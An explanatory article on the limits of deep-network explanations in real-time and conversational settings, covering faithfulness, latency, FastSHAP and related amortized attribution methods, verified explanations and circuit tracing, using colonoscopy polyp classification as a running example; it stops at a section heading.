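# Why explanations of deep networks are not yet reliable in real time or in conversation

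## What a live, two-way explanation has to do

A deep network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output using millions or billions of stored numbers. An automatic training procedure sets these numbers, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about why the network produced a particular output. An explanation is any output meant to tell a person why a model produced a given result, and explainable AI (often XAI) is the research field that builds explanations. Most work in the field has gone into static, one-off explanations, such as a ranked list of the inputs that mattered most. An operator, who uses or supervises a model while it runs and can act on its output, often also needs to get the explanation in time to act and to be able to ask a follow-up question.

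In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor moves a camera through the colon and looks for polyps, small growths on the lining. The doctor usually removes adenomas, which can develop into cancer, but can leave many other polyps in place. *A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps* (Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues, 2022) describes a device that labels each polyp on the live video as "adenoma" or "non-adenoma", taking less than 60 milliseconds a frame. When it lacks a clear result, it displays "no-prediction" or "analyzing". Doctors take anywhere from a fraction of a second to several minutes to judge a polyp, and they often change their minds as the angle or the light changes.

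Suppose the screen shows "non-adenoma" but the doctor had been leaning towards adenoma. In ordinary white light, the device agreed with the laboratory's examination of the tissue on 84.8% of the polyps it labelled, so about 15 labels in 100 are wrong, and the display, a box with a word beside it, doesn't show which ones. The *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* accepts such systems for describing polyps but considers them not yet ready to determine whether a polyp has to be removed. The doctor has to make that decision and would like to know why the device produced this label.

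To be useful at that moment, an explanation has to meet four requirements. It has to arrive while the camera is still on the polyp. It has to be faithful, because a reason that is merely medically plausible could lead the doctor to abandon a correct judgment. The doctor has to be able to question it. The device has only two classes, "adenoma" and "non-adenoma", and the second includes sessile serrated polyps, which the doctor must check for separately. A doctor who wonders whether this polyp is serrated needs to be able to ask, because a prepared explanation of "adenoma" against "non-adenoma" will not contain the answer. Finally, the doctor has to make better decisions with the explanation than with the label alone.

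Two of the four tests, faithfulness and utility, are standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) divides the quality of an explanation into faithfulness, plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). The other two tests, speed and the chance to ask again, come from the operator's situation. Plausibility is not a test here because a very plausible explanation can still mislead.

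### What the network computes

A deep network consists of layers of simple arithmetic. An image enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. An activation is the list of numbers that an internal layer computes for a given input. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the errors.

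In the colonoscopy device, software crops the frame around the polyp, leaving a margin of 50 pixels, and rescales the crop to 512 by 512 pixels. A ResNet18 network then estimates the probability that the polyp is an adenoma. A second network scores how clearly the frame shows the polyp, and another program combines both outputs over a moving window of frames. The word on the screen therefore depends on many forward passes, and an explanation of any single frame would cover only part of the computation behind it.

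A language model is a deep network that works on text. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and one forward pass produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a paragraph takes a hundred passes or more.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that a network can always be explained completely by printing every parameter and every operation. For a larger relative of the colonoscopy network, the paper counts about 50 million parameters and about 10 billion operations for a single image. A person checking one operation a second, without sleeping, would need more than 300 years. The numbers are also unlabelled, so none of them would be marked "blood vessels" or "smooth surface". Any explanation that a person can use therefore leaves out nearly all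 of this detail, and its value depends on whether it keeps the parts that mattered.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the model's output, and plausibility is the degree to which it sounds right to a person. A plausible explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, lean towards the outputs that come with them, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its output.

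The same doubt applies in practice to heatmaps in colonoscopy, which colour the area of an image that an algorithm supposedly used for its diagnosis. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in four algorithms, accuracy was higher where the heatmap covered more of the polyp. A doctor could reasonably treat a heatmap that strays from the polyp as a warning. But the finding is a correlation between sensible-looking pictures and correct answers, which also exists in the system with the random highlights.

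Jacovi and Goldberg's example of real harm is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, even by reading it carefully, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation.

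To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to intervene on the model. One common check erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and tests whether the output changes. Another makes a small change to the input that leaves the output the same and tests whether the explanation also stays the same. These checks can provide evidence against an explanation but do little to confirm it, and researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful on every input, since an explanation is by definition an approximation that loses information. They call for reporting the degree of faithfulness for a particular task or kind of input. This would also be more useful to an operator than a single verdict on the method.

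### How long a person can wait

The usual time limits come from research on people at computer terminals. In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968), Robert Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, estimated the acceptable delay for most of 17 kinds of response. Miller allowed 0.1 second for the feel of a key going down and about two seconds for most replies in a working exchange, and thought that delays of about 15 seconds rule out conversation.

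Designers now mostly quote a rounder set of figures. *Week 4*, a set of University of Chicago lecture notes on web programming, traces them to Miller and to 1991 work by Card and colleagues. In *Time Scales of UX*, Nielsen (2024) writes that a result feels like the user's own doing if it takes up to 0.1 second, and that users notice a delay of up to 1 second but keep their train of thought. At about 10 seconds, their attention drifts, and they have to find their place again when the answer comes. Nielsen added in January 2024 that most AI systems missed the one-second limit.

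These are rules of thumb. Miller called the original figures "best calculated guesses" and wanted them checked in studies of practised users doing real tasks. Forch and colleagues measured the shortest delay that people notice while using a mouse, in a 2017 experiment summarized by the Web Performance Calendar. The thresholds ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65.

Miller's reasoning matters more here than the exact numbers. A person working on a problem holds its pieces in short-term memory and loses some while waiting. Efficiency drops in steps as the wait grows, so for some tasks a ten-second answer may be no better than a one-minute answer. Miller also expected people at slow terminals to leave many questions unasked and many promising alternatives unexamined. Measuring latency (the time between asking for an explanation and receiving it) does not capture this effect.

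The task can also set a deadline. Miller distinguished such operating needs from psychological needs. An aircraft that drops below its stall speed falls, regardless of the pilot's patience. Similarly, a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, so if the explanation of a lane change takes one second to appear and two to read, the car travels more than 80 metres before the driver finishes reading. The explanation may still help the driver decide whether to leave the system on, but it comes too late for the lane change.

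A clinician has more time, but waiting for explanations lengthens the procedure. *Advancements in real-time oncology diagnosis* reports that computer-aided assessment of one small polyp takes about 40 seconds with a different system, which relies on extreme magnification, and weighs the longer procedure against fewer unnecessary removals. A five-second explanation is tolerable once, but over a dozen polyps it adds a minute to the examination.

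An auditor reviewing last quarter's loan decisions can wait overnight for an explanation because no process depends on it. But if each follow-up answer also takes a night, the auditor is likely to leave some questions unasked, which is the problem Miller worried about.

### Reliance

Reliance means acting on a model's output. Overreliance is following the model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. All three are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone can report great trust in a system and still overrule it, or distrust it and still follow its advice because they are short of time.

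The colonoscopy figures show why the distinction matters for judging explanations. In the comparison by Biffi and colleagues, doctors with one to three years of experience classified 74.9% of the polyps correctly without the device. A novice who followed the device's label on every polyp it labelled would reach about 85%, a gain of ten points without any explanation, and every remaining error would be a case of overreliance. A persuasive explanation could produce the same gain just by making novices follow the labels more often. Experts scored 82.2% on their own, so following every label would help them very little. They would benefit mainly from an explanation that helped them spot the wrong labels. A fair trial therefore compares people who see the output and an explanation with people who see only the output, and it counts overreliance and underreliance separately.

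An explanation is unlikely to correct a mistake that the device and the doctors share. On 15 of the 513 polyps, the device and all 21 doctors contradicted the laboratory. An explanation that the doctors found convincing would probably have confirmed them in their view. Biffi and colleagues suspect that problems in retrieving and processing the tissue account for some of these cases, so the doctors may not have been wrong every time.

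### How explanation came to be seen as a dialogue

By the mid-1980s, expert systems, which worked from hand-written rules, could give reasons for their conclusions, but the view that an explanation is one turn in a conversation came from the social sciences. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argued that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". For example, someone might ask why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If they mean "rather than winning by conventional means", the answer refers to the lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. If they mean "rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer is that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Hilton concluded that researchers should study the question together with its answer, and an explanation on its own can easily answer a question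 that nobody asked.

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications and brought this work to computer scientists. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, as in Hilton's account. They expect one or two causes selected from many. They also explain socially, fitting what they say to what they believe the listener already knows. Miller illustrates this with an invented exchange between a user and a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. The user asks why a picture was labeled "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it established that, the program highlights the legs it counted. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to its training examples. The user then objects that an octopus also has eight legs, and the program replies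 that it can only classify arthropods.

Answering these questions requires information about the picture, the processing, the training data and the program's design, but few explanation methods use more than one of these. The octopus reply is also the kind of answer that the doctor with the possibly serrated polyp needed, because it describes a limit of the system that no further detail about the image would have revealed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that explanation is iterative, because the two sides may need several rounds to clear up confusion.

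Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion by considering the problem of simplification. Gilpin and colleagues held that it is unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits the user cannot understand, and that systems should also offer more detailed descriptions. Others argued that users should be able to explore further after a first, simple explanation. A user might name a different alternative for comparison, ask for more detail about one group of cases, see the training examples that most influenced the output, or edit the input and see how the output changes. On this view, the user continues until satisfied. But satisfaction is a weak reason to stop, because people are satisfied when an explanation sounds plausible. Further questions help only if each answer is faithful.

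Practitioners say they want dialogue. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) reported half-hour interviews with 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used explanation tools at work. Of the 26, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. Asked what a dialogue system should offer, 24 wanted it to state the accuracy of its explanations, 23 wanted it to keep the context and take follow-up questions, and 21 wanted answers in real time. These requests are close to three of the four tests, and they come from people with no stake in the theory. However, the group was small, and the interviewers raised the idea of dialogue themselves when a participant did not. The interviews also did not test whether dialogue would improve participants' decisions.

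In the most recent work, some researchers go further and propose that a model should actively teach its user, while Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that timing, tone and the history of the exchange are part of the explanation itself. In one of their scenarios, a man planning a weekend trip asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant replies that it prioritized family-friendly parks because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He had mentioned both, and the answer satisfies him, but he cannot tell whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. Mathur and Desai warn that such a fluent and well-fitted answer may encourage too much trust. If he asks a follow-up question, the same assistant will answer it, and he will have no better way to check that answer.

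## FastSHAP and feature scores in a single pass

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the output over all the orders in which features could be added. For a given model, input and method of leaving features out, only one set of values is correct, so researchers can measure how far a fast approximation is from it. Nobody could check the travel assistant's reason this way, because nothing defined what a correct reason would have been.

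Shapley values are a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide credit among cooperating players. They require a great deal of computation for a large model. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) set out to produce them in a single forward pass.

### The exact calculation

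Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A first raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.3. Adding it after B raises the output from 0.3 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.6. The average, 0.45, is A's Shapley value. B contributes 0.1 when added first and 0.4 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither. Shapley values always add up in this way, a property known as efficiency.

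Even these exact scores don't show how A and B interact. A's score is 0.45, but removing A from the full input lowers the output by 0.6, because A and B together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. A different model, in which A always added 0.45 and B always added 0.25, would get the same scores. An operator who wants to know what would happen without A has to test that separately.

For d features, the value of feature i is

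φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

Here v(S) is the model's output when only the features in subset S are present. The sum runs over every S that lacks feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size that lack i. The formula averages feature i's contribution within each subset size, then averages those averages across the sizes.

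Every added feature doubles the number of subsets, because each existing subset can either include it or leave it out. Two features have 4 subsets, 12 have 4,096, and 60 have more than a billion billion. If evaluating the model on one subset takes 10 milliseconds, computing the exact Shapley values takes about 41 seconds for 12 features and about 365 million years for 60.

### Sampling with KernelSHAP

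KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, turns the sum into a fitting problem. A program runs the model on a sample of subsets and looks for scores that predict the results by simple addition: the output for a subset should be close to the output with no features plus the scores of the features in the subset. The program chooses the scores that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible, which statisticians call weighted least squares. The weight of a subset is

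(d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|))

When the fit uses these weights and includes every subset, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. The weights favour very small and very large subsets. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), for example, applies KernelSHAP to 100 adjectives, so the subsets that contain a single adjective together weigh about 25 times as much as all the subsets of 50. For the empty and full subsets, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The scores have to fit those two cases exactly, so they must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty subsets.

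The two-feature example can be solved by hand. On their own, the subsets {A} and {B} would give scores of 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4 instead of 0.70. Both subsets have the same weight, so the best fit divides the missing 0.3 equally, and the scores are again 0.45 and 0.25.

With more than a few features, the program can only sample subsets, so each run draws different ones and gives different scores for the same input. The same happens with permutation sampling, a related method that draws random orders of the features and averages the contributions. In the example, a single draw gives either 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, or 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, so half of all single draws rank B above A. A's score is typically off by about 0.05 when averaged over 10 orders and by about 0.005 over 1,000, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much computation.

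Language models also add variation, because software usually samples each token from the model's probabilities. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees behind Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. If v(S) changes between runs, even a sum over every subset gives scores that vary. Which guarantees still hold then depends on the implementation.

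### How FastSHAP learns the scores

Jethani and colleagues move the heavy computation into a training phase. They train a second network, the explainer, which takes an input and outputs a score for every feature and every class. The explanations are amortized, meaning that the explainer learns in advance and then produces each new explanation in a single pass.

The obvious way to train an explainer would use many inputs together with their correct Shapley values, but computing those values is the original problem. FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's fitting error instead. In each training step, a program draws an input, a class and a random subset S, choosing subsets in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. The explainer predicts scores for the whole input. The program then computes

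loss = (v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of φᵢ over the features in S)²

where v(∅) is the output with no features, and adjusts the explainer's parameters to reduce this loss. KernelSHAP solves the fitting problem from scratch for every input, whereas the explainer solves it for all the training inputs together and can reuse what similar inputs have in common.

Suppose the explainer outputs 0.46 for A and 0.24 for B in the two-feature example. For the subset {A}, the model's output rises by 0.3, so the squared error is (0.3 − 0.46)² = 0.0256. For {B} it is 0.0196, which makes the total 0.0452. The correct scores, 0.45 and 0.25, give a total of 0.0450, the lowest for any pair that adds up to 0.70. Training therefore moves the explainer towards the correct scores even though nobody has computed them. But the lowest possible loss is not zero and differs from input to input, so we cannot tell from a low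 loss how close the explainer's scores are to the correct ones.

The loss also requires v(S), the output for an incomplete input, but most classifiers only accept complete inputs. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a third network, the surrogate model. Its inputs have a special mask value in place of the missing features, and it learns to match the original model's output for the complete input. Many complete inputs share the same visible part, so the surrogate does best by predicting the original model's average output over those inputs. One pass of the surrogate then gives v(S).

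The last step adjusts the scores so that they add up to the correct total. Suppose the raw scores for A and B are 0.42 and 0.20, which add up to 0.62 instead of 0.70. The program divides the missing 0.08 equally and gets 0.46 and 0.24. These scores are still wrong, since the true values are 0.45 and 0.25. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never moves the scores as a whole further from the true values, and here it reduces the squared distance from 0.0034 to 0.0002. It can still make a single score worse. Raw scores of 0.45 and 0.17 become 0.49 and 0.21, so the score for A was correct before the correction and is wrong after it. Raw scores of 0.10 and 0.60 already add up to 0.70, so the program leaves them unchanged, even though they wrongly put B far ahead of A. Since the program makes every set of scores add up, a correct total is no evidence that the scores are right.

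### How close and how fast

Jethani and colleagues tested accuracy on census records (12 features), bank marketing data (17), online news articles (60) and company accounts used to predict bankruptcy (96). They obtained the right answers by running KernelSHAP until it converged. They then counted how many model evaluations each sampling method needed to get as close to those answers as FastSHAP. These are the counts for the census, news and bankruptcy data, with the time they would take at 10 milliseconds an evaluation, one after another:

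| Method | Model evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 | 12–20 seconds |
| KernelSHAP, pairing each subset with its complement | 250–1,000 | 2.5–10 seconds |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 | 3–10 seconds |
| Permutation sampling with matched orders | 200–500 | 2–5 seconds |
| FastSHAP | one pass of the explainer | about 0.01 second, if the explainer is as large as the model |

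By Nielsen's figures, users' attention can drift during a wait of 12 to 20 seconds, but they won't notice a delay of a hundredth of a second. The best sampling method narrows this gap, and hardware that evaluates many subsets at once narrows it further. The exact calculation takes only 41 seconds for the census data, so an auditor working with its 12 features has little reason to approximate.

These tests don't measure how well the surrogate represents the original model, because the surrogate supplied v(S) both for FastSHAP and for the right answers. If the surrogate misrepresents the original model, FastSHAP can match those answers closely and still describe the original model badly.

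Computing the correct scores for images was not feasible, so Jethani and colleagues divided each picture into 196 squares and tested the rankings by removing the highest-scoring squares first. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy during removal averaged 0.51 with FastSHAP's ranking and 0.68 with KernelSHAP's, where lower is better. When they started from an empty picture and added the highest-scoring squares first, a version of KernelSHAP that used the surrogate did slightly better than FastSHAP, at 0.82 against 0.79. FastSHAP took about 2.4 milliseconds per image and standard KernelSHAP about 65 seconds.

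GradCAM, an older method that builds a heatmap from the last layers of an image network, took 18 milliseconds on the same images. It did almost as well as FastSHAP in the removal test (0.52) but worse when squares were added (0.74). An operator would not notice the difference between 2 and 18 milliseconds, so the reason to prefer FastSHAP is its better test results. The theoretical support is weaker for images than for tabular data, because the image version leaves out the correction that makes scores add up, and the proof that the training target is the true Shapley values depends on that correction. Without it, the training targets in the two-feature example would be 0.30 and 0.10.

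FastSHAP produces scores for every class, so an operator can subtract one class's scores from another's to see why the model favored the first. The doctor who suspects a serrated polyp would still get no answer, because the device has no class for it. Later systems present similar scores through a conversational interface. Jethani and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions with FastSHAP's scores.

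### Training cost, missing features and unfamiliar inputs

Training the explainer took about 2.4 hours for Imagenette and 11.6 hours for CIFAR-10, a larger set of small pictures. This is faster than running KernelSHAP on each image once there are more than about 135 images for Imagenette or 1,500 for CIFAR-10. But the explainer is trained for one particular model. If a hospital updates its classifier and keeps the old explainer, the screen will still show scores for the old model.

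How features are removed matters as much as speed. A program can use a surrogate, fill the gaps with values from other records, or insert a fixed value such as the average. Jethani and colleagues tried all three on the marketing data, and FastSHAP kept its advantage each time. But the explainer learns whichever definition of removal it is given, and the definitions produce different scores. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores the postcode, but people in some postcodes earn more. A surrogate gives the postcode credit because it carries information about income. Replacing the postcode with a fixed value never changes the output, so the postcode scores zero. Both scores are correct Shapley values, but an applicant who wants to know whether moving house would help needs the second, and the scores don't show which method produced them.

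A trained explainer is also least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, which is a problem because operators are most likely to ask for an explanation when a case looks odd. The proof guarantees exact values only for data like the training set, and only with enough data, a large enough network and perfect training. Sampling methods don't have this weakness because they query the model again for each explanation.

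Errors occur on ordinary inputs too. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example in which a language model classifies a lukewarm pizza review as negative. A slow, high-quality explanation attributes this to the words "not amazing". The amortized explanation misses those words and gets the role of "Better than" wrong. It looks just like a good explanation, and asking again won't reveal the error because a trained explainer gives the same scores every time, whereas repeated sampling would have exposed variation in the scores.

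Monteiro Paes and colleagues train the explainer 20 times from different random starting points and treat disagreement between the 20 as a sign of a poor explanation. An alternative that takes less computation is to train one more network to predict the explainer's error. On reviews, the average squared error was 0.11 overall but less than 0.07 for the half of cases that looked most reliable. On a set of possibly toxic texts, it was 0.032 overall and less than 0.007 for the half that looked most reliable.

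For the doubtful cases, their system blends the fast scores with sampled ones. With 12 random orders, a text of 100 tokens needs 1,201 model evaluations, or 12 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. The operator would get instant answers except in the doubtful cases. That would be reasonable for someone reviewing flagged posts, but a driver could not wait that long. The networks that flag doubtful cases are also trained on the same kind of data, so they may fail on the most unusual inputs as well.

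### Learning from noisy answers

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found a simpler way to train explainers. They label each training input with a quick, rough estimate of its Shapley values and train the explainer to predict the labels. The two-feature example shows why this can work. If each label comes from one random order, A's label is 0.3 half the time and 0.6 the other half. An explainer trained to minimize squared error over many similar inputs will predict the average, 0.45.

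This works only if the errors cancel out on average. If the labels for A were 0.1 too high on average, the network would learn 0.55, and more data would only bring its output closer to that wrong value. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with an estimator known to be biased, which produced poor explainers. Unbiased noise only slows training, though very heavy noise can make it fail.

Covert and colleagues tested the method on photographs divided into 196 patches, with KernelSHAP labels from as few as 512 samples each. The trained network's predictions were much closer to the correct values than the labels it was trained on. It was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, which would take 100 to 400 seconds per image at 10 milliseconds per sample. Given the same total computation, including training, it was more accurate than separate KernelSHAP runs on collections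 of 250 to 10,000 images. It was about as accurate as FastSHAP, so its main advantage over FastSHAP is that it works with any unbiased estimator and needs no special loss. Covert and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how much computation a given accuracy will require.

### Fast attribution for large models

Sampling is even slower for long texts, which need more samples. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that estimating Shapley values by sampling takes 3.47 seconds per text on one data-centre graphics processor, more than 150 times as long as a single pass of the small language model being explained. Recent methods for large models mostly abandon Shapley values and instead predict how much the output would change if one part of the input were removed, which takes less computation to measure.

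Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the attention weights that a language model already computes. Each time the model processes a token, components called attention heads assign these weights to the earlier tokens. Averaging the weights over all heads gives an instant but unreliable explanation, because the heads have different functions. For example, when a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football report, one head put most of its weight on the three field-goal distances, while two others gave more weight to unrelated words.

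The method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each attention head that sets how much the head counts. It deletes random parts of many training texts, records how the probability of the model's answer changes, and fits the coefficients to those changes. To explain a new answer, it only has to combine the model's existing attention weights using these coefficients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found AT2 about as accurate as methods that repeat the deletions for every answer, with a fraction of the computation. They also used the scores to cut unimportant passages from the material a model was given, and the model's answers improved.

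*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that reason at length about a picture. Its system, VSTREAM, divides the picture into meaningful regions and shows which ones support each step of the reasoning while the model is still writing. Training took 2,000 examples and about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The trained system computed scores for ten tokens in 0.024 seconds, while a strong method that works backwards through the network took 2.6 seconds. People read about six tokens a second, so of the two methods only VSTREAM keeps up with the reader.

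To check faithfulness, Kang and colleagues blocked the model's access to regions of the picture and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, VSTREAM scored 0.72 and the slower method 0.71. Random scores reached 0.31, so the useful range runs from about 0.31 to 1. When VSTREAM was trained on one type of task, such as mathematics, and tested on another, such as reading documents, it scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Training on a mixture of all five types removed this drop, but an operator cannot assume that every new task will resemble the mixture.

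A second weakness, which matters more to someone supervising the model, is that VSTREAM learned only from cases the model answered correctly. When the model is heading for a wrong answer, the match between predicted and real effects starts to deteriorate about a fifth of the way through the reasoning. Kang and colleagues treat this drop as an early warning, but measuring it requires the slow tests of real effects that VSTREAM was built to avoid. The highlighted regions also wander more in failing cases, which can be measured from the fast scores alone. After 30% of the reasoning, this signal ranks a failing case above a successful one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

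In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer for image classifiers directly on the removal test, so that removing its top-ranked pixels lowers the classifier's confidence as fast as possible. One pass takes 0.016 seconds, while the slowest method in their comparison takes 13.6 seconds. A user with more time can adjust the explainer to a particular image in three extra steps. This takes 0.55 seconds, gives the best overall results in the comparison and may also help with unfamiliar images. The explainer still needs retraining for every new classifier, and its test results vary depending on whether the removed pixels are replaced with black, grey or a blurred copy.

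### Explanations with formal guarantees

None of these methods can guarantee that a particular explanation is right, but formal explanation methods can. They find a set of features and prove that, as long as those features keep their values, no change to the others within a stated limit can alter the class. The explanation is this set of features instead of a list of scores.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the example of a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. A program lets one more measurement vary at a time and uses a verifier, software that proves properties of networks, to check whether the class could now change. The verifier proves that the class could not change for the first five, so they remain free to vary. It finds values of the sixth that flip the class, so the sixth belongs to the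 explanation. It runs out of time on the seventh, which standard methods would then add to the explanation, although it may be irrelevant. De Palma and colleagues instead mark it as unknown and continue. The final explanation lists three measurements that can flip the class and one that the verifier could not settle. The practitioners whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to include their own accuracy, and this one does so for each feature.

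The procedure is slow because it calls a verifier repeatedly, and the verifier's work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *FAME* (2026) notes that the number of calls grows with the number of features and that each call has to wait for the one before, so they cannot run in parallel. It proposes a method that needs no fixed order and uses less complete checks that need less computation and run on graphics processors. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares methods by how small an explanation they reach within limits of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds, depending on the images.

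De Palma and colleagues cut the average time to explain a handwritten digit from 183 seconds to 21, but on a network with only 20 internal units. Their fastest average on any network was 14 seconds. On a network with about 230,000 units, the average was 74 minutes for a digit and nearly two hours for a small colour photograph. The standard kind of explanation took more than seven hours for a photograph. Each average for this network comes from only three images. The explanation of a digit covered 457 of its 784 pixels on average, and the verifier had not reached a result for more than half of those.

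The first layer of the colonoscopy network alone computes about four million values for each frame, so a verified explanation of a polyp detection in live video is far from feasible. The auditor who can wait overnight has a better chance of getting a verified explanation if the loan model is small and has few inputs.

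## Circuit tracing and probes in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A feature attribution for this answer could score the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but not "Texas", which is not in the prompt. It therefore could not show whether the model first worked out the state or had memorized the answer.

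Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by describing its parts and how they influence one another. One of their methods, circuit tracing, maps the internal steps behind a single token, and a trained analyst may need hours to read the map. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. It gives its result while the model is still writing, but the result is only a number.

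### A readable substitute for the model

A network's neurons, the units that each compute one number, are the obvious parts to describe, but many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to separate the concepts mixed together in an activation. It converts the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few that are not. Many entries respond to something a person can name, such as a city. Researchers call the entries features, but unlike the features that Shapley values score, they are not parts of the input.

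Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, which makes it easier to calculate how features act on one another. Besides its attention heads, which move information between tokens, a language model has MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each token. The transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs. For layer l, it computes

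a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) × x(l))

ŷ(l) = the sum of D(k→l) × a(k) over all layers k up to l

Here x(l) is the model's activation, a(l) is the list of feature values, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. E and D are learned matrices, and ŷ(l) is the approximation of the MLP's output. Training reduces the difference between ŷ(l) and the real output and penalizes many active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

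When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts where that token was not obvious. To explain a particular prompt, they therefore add the remaining difference at each layer as an "error node", which has no interpretation, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections force the substitute to give exactly the same output as the original, just as FastSHAP's last step forces the scores to add up, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

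### Building and pruning the graph

An attribution graph shows the active features and their influence on one another and on the output. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the direct influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the value of feature s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct paths between the two. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a value of 5 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature. Its influence is 3.0. If another feature contributes 0.8 and an error node contributes −0.3, the total input to "Texas" is 3.5, and most of it comes from "Dallas".

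Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A program therefore estimates how much each node influences the output, directly and indirectly, and removes the weakest nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a 20% reduction in the share of the behavior explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

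People then have to name the features. They look at texts in which a feature is active and at the tokens it makes more likely, and they group features that play the same role. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped when the model is completing an acronym, because then it only matters that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues found their own labels more reliable than automated ones, and they found no automatic grouping method that was good enough.

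Human labels for features can also be wrong. In addition problems, the researchers could check a feature against every pair of numbers up to 99, and they found that they had made many mistakes when labelling from example texts alone. For example, they had labelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as representing any sum ending in 5. A graph with correct connections can therefore still mislead readers if its labels are wrong.

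### Testing the Dallas graph

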